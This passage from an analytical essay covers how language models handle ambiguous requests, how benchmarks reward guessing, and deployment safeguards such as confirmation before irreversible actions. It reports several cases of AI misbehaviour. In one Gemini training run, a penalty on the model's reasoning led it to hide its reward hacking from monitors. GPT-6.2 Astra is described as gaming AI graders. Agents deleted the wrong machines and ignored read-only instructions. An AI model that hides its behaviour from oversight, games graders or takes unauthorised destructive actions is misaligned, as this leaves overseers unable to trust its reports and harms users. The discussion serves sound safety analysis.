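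Their answers improved much less. When the models correctly chose to ask, Llama's final answer was right 28% of the time and Qwen's 18%. Across all the ambiguous questions, including those where they failed to ask, they were right 19% and 13% of the time. Training on more conversations written by GPT-4o helped only a little, and adding written reasoning sometimes made the results worse.

The paper attributes the problem to how models interpret the user's reply, but its scoring can't establish that, because the first step counts any question as correct. If the model asks about the wrong thing, the simulated user says only that the question is irrelevant, and the model has to answer without the missing detail. Some of the failures must therefore come from irrelevant questions, as the paper acknowledges.

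The self-distillation results, however, fit the same pattern. SFT taught Llama 3.1 8B to hold back, but the model recovered well under half of the lost accuracy until the second stage trained the final answer directly. A developer who measured only how often the model asks would have missed this shortfall and stopped after the first stage.

### Why a successful repair does not prove the origin

Self-distillation and the mediator both work on the same failure, in which models get lost, but self-distillation changes only the weights and the mediator changes only the conversation. A successful repair therefore doesn't show whether the failure comes from training.

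By the counterfactual test, each repair shows that its factor matters. But Chen and colleagues changed the weights by adding a training stage at the end, which doesn't show which earlier stage made the model answer too soon. Their training would presumably work equally well whether the habit came from forum posts in pretraining, SFT data with no missing details, or judges who preferred complete answers. To separate these causes, researchers would have to change the suspected stage and repeat every stage after it.

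A failed repair is even weaker evidence of where these behaviors originate. Four prompts and gates worked poorly with small models, but restating the user's words helped GPT-4o, so the context clearly affects the behavior even where an instruction doesn't work.

Repairs better show what a model lacks. In self-distillation, almost all the answers come from the model itself, so it can't have learned much new mathematics from them. As a check, Chen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write all its own training replies, including the requests for more detail, and it still reached 70.1. The model already had the mathematical ability, but the conversation had kept it from using that ability.

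The boundary between the two kinds of repair isn't firm either, because developers can turn a procedure that runs at inference into training data. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) have several models answer the same request, group the answers by meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. If three of five models name Aileen Quinn and two name Quvenzhané Wallis, the entropy is 0.67 (in natural logarithms), above the method's threshold of 0.45, which suggests the request needs clarifying. The system then tests several questions with simulated replies and keeps the one that reduces the disagreement most. Because running all this for every user would be slow and expensive, Yang and colleagues run it once to produce examples, then train a single model to make the decision directly. The trained model's tendency to ask would be in its weights, although the information about when to ask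 came from comparing outputs.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

No published trial yet shows whether it is better to make repairs in training or at inference. On mathematics, self-distillation closed 75% to 100% of the gap and the mediator closed 44% to 57%, but the figures come from different models. Liu and colleagues also put the pieces of each problem into a logical order, which the original test does not do, and measured the gap from the problem's original wording, not from the pieces in one message.

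A fair trial would give both repairs the same starting model, simulated user, order of pieces, scoring and examples to learn from. The trained models had a whole collection of split mathematics problems, the mediator had five instructions per task, and the prompts in the self-distillation study had no examples. An engineer could use a few hundred practice problems to test dozens of prompts and keep the best.

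Costs need the same treatment. Training is a one-time expense, whereas a mediator adds a second model call to every turn for as long as the product runs. The trial should therefore count all the tokens each system uses, including those the user never sees, and spread the cost of training over the expected number of conversations. It should also report how each repair affects performance on complete requests, because a test of conversations alone would not show the smallest Llama's loss.

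The most useful trial would test the two repairs separately and together. Suppose training alone raised a model's score by 20 points and rewriting alone raised it by 15. If using both raised it by 21, the two repairs would mostly be fixing the same conversations, and a developer could choose the cheaper one. If using both raised it by 33, they would mostly be fixing different conversations, and using both would be worth the extra money.

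## Placing safety measures in training, evaluation and decoding

Whether a fix is worth its drawbacks depends on how much harm the failure does. A user who hears about the wrong Annie loses a few seconds. When GPT-5.6 Sol deleted virtual machines 5, 6 and 7 instead of 1, 2 and 3, no correction could have recovered work stored only on them. Silent guesses become a safety problem when a model acts on them before anyone can object, as an agent may when it deletes files, sends an email or buys something.

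Long outputs are risky partly because people read less carefully as they go on. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 2% of the first chapters of its reports and 6% of the last chapters, and readers catch 90% of the errors in first chapters but only 20% of those in last chapters. An uncaught error then remains in 0.2% of first chapters and 4.8% of last chapters. Uncaught errors are 24 times as common in last chapters, even though drift only tripled the rate at which the model makes errors.

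A model can also do harm without misunderstanding its user. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) examines terms with several legitimate meanings, such as "hate speech" or "qualified". Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model settles on one meaning and bypasses the debate through which people would normally decide. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its whole library catalogue to comply with a law against books that depict "sex acts". Different models also apply incompatible definitions of hate speech, so a platform that changes its moderation model may change its rules without anyone deciding to.

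People and institutions routinely settle what disputed terms mean, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often pick one meaning to be useful. They worry that a model applies its choice on a huge scale and that users tend to treat its confident prose as final. A court or a school board, by contrast, usually has to give reasons, and people can appeal its decisions. A clarifying question can establish which Annie a user meant, because the user knows, but it doesn't help much with a term like "hate speech", because no single user can say what it covers.

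### When to ask and when to act

A model should ask a clarifying question when the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause is greater than the loss from asking. Suppose the loss from asking is 1 (perhaps a minute of the user's time) and the model has a 5% chance of having misread the request. If a mistake would cause a loss of 100, acting without asking has an expected loss of 5, so the model should ask. If a mistake would cause a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.1, so the model should act. The chance of error above which it should ask is therefore 1% when the loss is 100 and 50% when the loss is 2.

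The model can also act and state its assumption. Suppose that reading the extra sentence carries a penalty of 0.02 and that making a correction carries a penalty of 1, the same as answering a question. Suppose also that a correction fully repairs the mistake if the user can still undo it.

| Chance of error | Loss from an uncorrected error | Silent guess | Ask first | Act and state the assumption |
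|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2, can be undone | 0.10 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 40% | 2, can be undone | 0.80 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 100, can be undone | 5.00 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 100, can't be undone | 5.00 | 1 | 5.02 |

Stating the assumption has the smallest downside in every row except the last, which is a strong reason to make it the default. It also makes an undo function much more useful. If an agent moves files to a recycle bin and names them in its reply, a user who meant other files can restore them. After a permanent deletion, the user would know which files were lost but couldn't recover them.

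These figures hold only if the user reads the sentence and notices that it is wrong. An agent may work overnight with nobody reading, and an assumption on page 40 of a report is easy to miss. The figures also depend on the question being a good one. If it would catch only one misreading in ten, asking prevents an expected loss of just 0.5 in the last row, which is less than the loss from asking.

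The model's estimate of the risk is the least reliable part of the calculation. If it puts the chance of error at 0.5% when the true figure is 5%, it will calculate an expected loss of 0.5 and go ahead with the irreversible action. An error of this size is plausible, because the models that Su and Cardie tested were often little better than chance at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. The size of the loss is often easier to judge. Software can recognise a command that deletes files without an estimate of how likely the model is to have misunderstood, so requiring confirmation for such actions makes sense whatever the model's confidence.

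### What training can reach

Training affects every product built on a model, including those whose developers never thought about ambiguity. Of the three places, only training lets a developer change how likely the model is to ask a question or state an assumption when the prompt mentions neither. Trials with small models show that this can work. But changes made in training are slow to reverse, and a developer can't know during training whether a future user's folder will have a backup, so training can at most teach the model a general sense of when mistakes are serious.

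A reward for clarifying questions has to depend on whether the request needs one, or the model may learn to ask about everything. Rewarding stated assumptions has a similar problem. The model could add "assuming you mean the usual version" to every reply, which is over-generation and tells the user nothing. A developer could instead show the judge two replies that are identical except that one states an assumption, and reward that one when the request is ambiguous and the other when it is clear. This requires requests that people have already checked for ambiguity.

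Penalties are riskier, because a model can avoid one by hiding the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. This happened in a small training run that was not part of any released model. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

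If those signs track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the original 100 went unmentioned, compared with about 46 of the later 126, so unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought it was going well.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it, although it comes from one pair of runs. Google treats the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

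The experiment was about cheating, not ambiguous requests, but a developer could easily make the same mistake when trying to reduce silent guesses. DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning about the prompt "1" included the option of asking for clarification before the model guessed. If training penalized reasoning that identifies an ambiguity and then ignores it, the model could improve its score either by asking the user or by leaving the ambiguity out of its reasoning. Leaving it out is easier to learn if questions are also penalized elsewhere, and the developer would then lose the best sign that the model had detected the ambiguity. It is safer to reward only the response the user sees, so that people can still use the reasoning as a check.

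Even a well-aimed reward depends on a grader that knows what the user wanted. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and says that "mission creep" is common as a result. This is one person's judgement, not a measurement, but the behaviour he describes is what we should expect if a grader sees only a request and an impressive result, since extra work then looks like a bonus.

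### Changing what tests reward

Changing a test is much easier than changing a model, and a popular test affects every company that competes on it. But a test influences model behaviour only if developers use its results to choose or train models. It can also mislead them if it measures something slightly different from the failure they care about.

Some tests of factual knowledge already penalize wrong guesses. One is AA-Omniscience, which covers a broad range of topics. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), both from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, report recent models' results on this test. The table shows how often each model guessed when it could not answer correctly.

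| Model | Report | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

Better models can guess more often. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's overall index but guessed more often. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten percentage points more than Argon, and its guessing rate was also higher.

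The choice of score can change which model looks best. The two Gemini models' overall scores on this test (54 for Carbon and 46 for Argon) are consistent with subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. If Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 was calculated the same way, it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly, compared with 58% and 5% for Carbon. Opus would then rank above Carbon on accuracy alone but below it when wrong answers are penalized.

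Kalai and colleagues argue that special tests for hallucination won't change much while the main benchmarks continue to reward guessing, so the main benchmarks themselves have to change. One of them now has. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a version of its main index in which accuracy on this test counts for 10 points out of 100 and not hallucinating counts for 5. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others. If it always guesses, its accuracy is 72% and its guessing rate is 100%, which earns 7.2 points. If it declines whenever it doesn't know, it earns 6 points for accuracy and all 5 for not guessing. (This takes the second part to be 100% minus the guessing rate.)

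Five points out of 100 can be a meaningful incentive, since only one point separated Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at the top of the new index when it launched. Cutting a guessing rate from 50% to zero would add 2.5 points, minus whatever the model lost by giving up guesses that would have been correct.

None of these figures measures how models handle ambiguity. A model could admit every gap in its knowledge and still name Aileen Quinn without mentioning the other two films, since it knows who played Annie in 1982. When the firm updated the test in October, it also revised the ambiguous questions. This makes the test a fairer measure of knowledge, but it doesn't reward a model for having learned to ask good questions. The firm's separate Artificial Analysis Decision Index includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline, which differs from an option to ask.

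### Counting wrong assumptions and needless questions

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of how models handle ambiguous requests. Each request comes with a short list of preferences that identify the intended reading. A simulated user, who can reveal only what is on the list, answers relevant questions and tells the model to use its best judgement on anything else. If the model answers based on the wrong reading, the user points out what it got wrong. The conversation ends when the answer fits all the preferences, or after ten turns.

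The researchers count wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. An irrelevant question is penalized less early in the conversation, when there is more to find out. For example, if there are two possible readings and one missing preference, an irrelevant question at the start counts half as much as a repeated one. A conversation with none of these faults is "clean". The table gives GPT-5.4's results with no special instruction, with an instruction to ask whenever a request is ambiguous, and with a prompt refined on records of earlier conversations. The three middle columns are averages per conversation.

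| Requests and instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, none | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| General knowledge, ask if ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| General knowledge, refined prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |
| Databases, none | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36.0% |
| Databases, ask if ambiguous | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17.4% |
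| Databases, refined prompt | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 44.8% |

Telling the model to ask clarifying questions removed about two thirds of the wrong assumptions, but it added far more needless questions than it removed wrong assumptions. On general knowledge, the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. The same instruction helped on a third kind of task, charts, where it raised the share of clean conversations from 19.9% to 29.6%.

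To write the refined prompt, the researchers had a coding assistant review 600 of GPT-5.4's conversations for recurring mistakes. They repeated the review in reverse order and kept only the instructions that appeared both times. This prompt produced the most clean conversations on all three kinds of task, though the 600 conversations came from the same collections as the test. Even with this prompt, most conversations contained a wrong assumption. A team that used the test to choose between checkpoints could select for the same balance in the model's weights.

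The low scores without instructions partly reflect the test's design. The general knowledge part has 1,142 questions with 3,649 intended readings, and each reading gets its own conversation. A model that always answers immediately with a single reading can match at most one reading per question, or 31.3% of conversations. GPT-5.4's score of 31.8% is therefore about the highest that guessing can achieve. Real users mostly mean the common reading, so the same guesses would be right more often for them.

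The test also leaves out much of what matters for safety. Its simulated user notices and corrects every wrong assumption, but the most dangerous guesses are the ones nobody notices. The test scores a wrong assumption the same whether or not the model stated it, and whether it would have produced a bad chart or deleted a database. Because every request is ambiguous, the test also can't detect when a model asks unnecessary questions about clear requests. A safety version would add clear requests, give extra credit for assumptions that a user could see, and weight each error by the severity of its consequences.

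Tests of length should be paired with tests of completeness. GPT-6.2 Sol lost 14 points on a set of questions about code because, according to Artificial Analysis, it was more likely than its predecessor to leave key facts out of its answers. OpenAI's models were also among those that used the fewest tokens. Artificial Analysis doesn't link the omissions to the low token use, but a team that tracked only tokens would have seen no problem.

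### Limits and resets in deployment

A company can change decoding and the software around a model within hours, one product at a time, and can reverse the change just as quickly. But these changes apply only where someone installs them, and most don't alter the model's tendencies.

Since a cap on length can cut off a stated assumption, developers should ask models to state assumptions at the top of a reply, where people are also more likely to read them. For agents, limits on actions are more useful than limits on words. An agent that may spend at most $50 and change at most five files can still misread a request, but it can't do much damage before someone checks its work.

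A developer who tests a cap carefully may still not know what users of an open model receive, because other companies can host it. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) notes that these hosts cap output lengths, compress the weights and sometimes introduce bugs. The firm compared 103 hosted versions of six open models with copies it ran itself, and 24 were significantly less accurate. At the usual 95% level, chance would account for only two or three. The index measures tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long texts, but not clarifying questions, so safety behaviour would need a separate check on each host.

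Resetting the context is the most direct measure against drift. The software starts a new conversation that contains the user's current requirements and leaves out the model's old attempts. A reset should carry over decisions and the reasons for them, because Claude Code became forgetful when a bug deleted the reasoning behind its earlier edits. It should also mark which requirements came from the user and which the model assumed. Otherwise, the new conversation presents the model's silent guesses as established facts.

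When a model writes a long report, the software can reset between chapters and have a fresh copy of the model check each chapter against the original request. The fresh copy doesn't have the earlier mistakes in its context, but it shares the weights that produced them, so it may miss the same things. People who rely on the report could also check a few chapters at random, so that the last chapter is as likely to be checked as the first.

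A platform that uses a model for content moderation needs to settle its definitions before deployment. If two reasonable definitions of hate speech disagree about 2% of a million posts, a model that silently picks one decides the outcome for 20,000 posts. The platform can instead choose a definition once, publish it and put it in the prompt, which costs very little per post. It can also send borderline posts to people and let users appeal. A written definition will still leave some cases unclear, but the platform, rather than the model's developer, is then responsible for which ones.

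### Confirmation before irreversible actions

An agent should get the user's approval before doing anything it can't undo. The software has to enforce this, because a model may ignore an instruction in the prompt, as Kimi K3 sometimes did with read-only files. Software that inspects the actual command can also request confirmation of accidental deletions, which the model can't flag itself, such as GPT-5.6's wiping of a user's home directory.

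The request for approval must also show how the agent has interpreted the task. In the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the user had asked for three virtual machines to be deleted, so "Delete three virtual machines?" would not have revealed the mistake, but "Delete machines 5, 6 and 7? I could not find 1, 2 and 3" would have. An email agent should show the full address, not just "Send to Alex?", and a shopping agent should show the item, the price and whether the user can return it.

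Each confirmation takes some of the user's attention. If each one counts as a loss of 1, 200 confirmations a day outweigh a single loss of 100, and a user who has approved 199 harmless requests may well approve the next without reading it. Confirmation therefore works best when few actions need it, and developers can reduce that number by making more actions reversible, for instance with backups, drafts and a delay before emails are sent. The agent can then proceed on a stated assumption and ask for confirmation only before payments, permanent deletions and messages to other people.

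If the user is away, the agent can do everything that doesn't depend on the answer and leave the irreversible step for later. But the delay may also do harm. A security agent that waits all night for permission to disconnect a hacked server could cause more harm than one that disconnects the wrong server for an hour. Owners of such systems need to decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone, because an agent that waits by default is also guessing what they would want.
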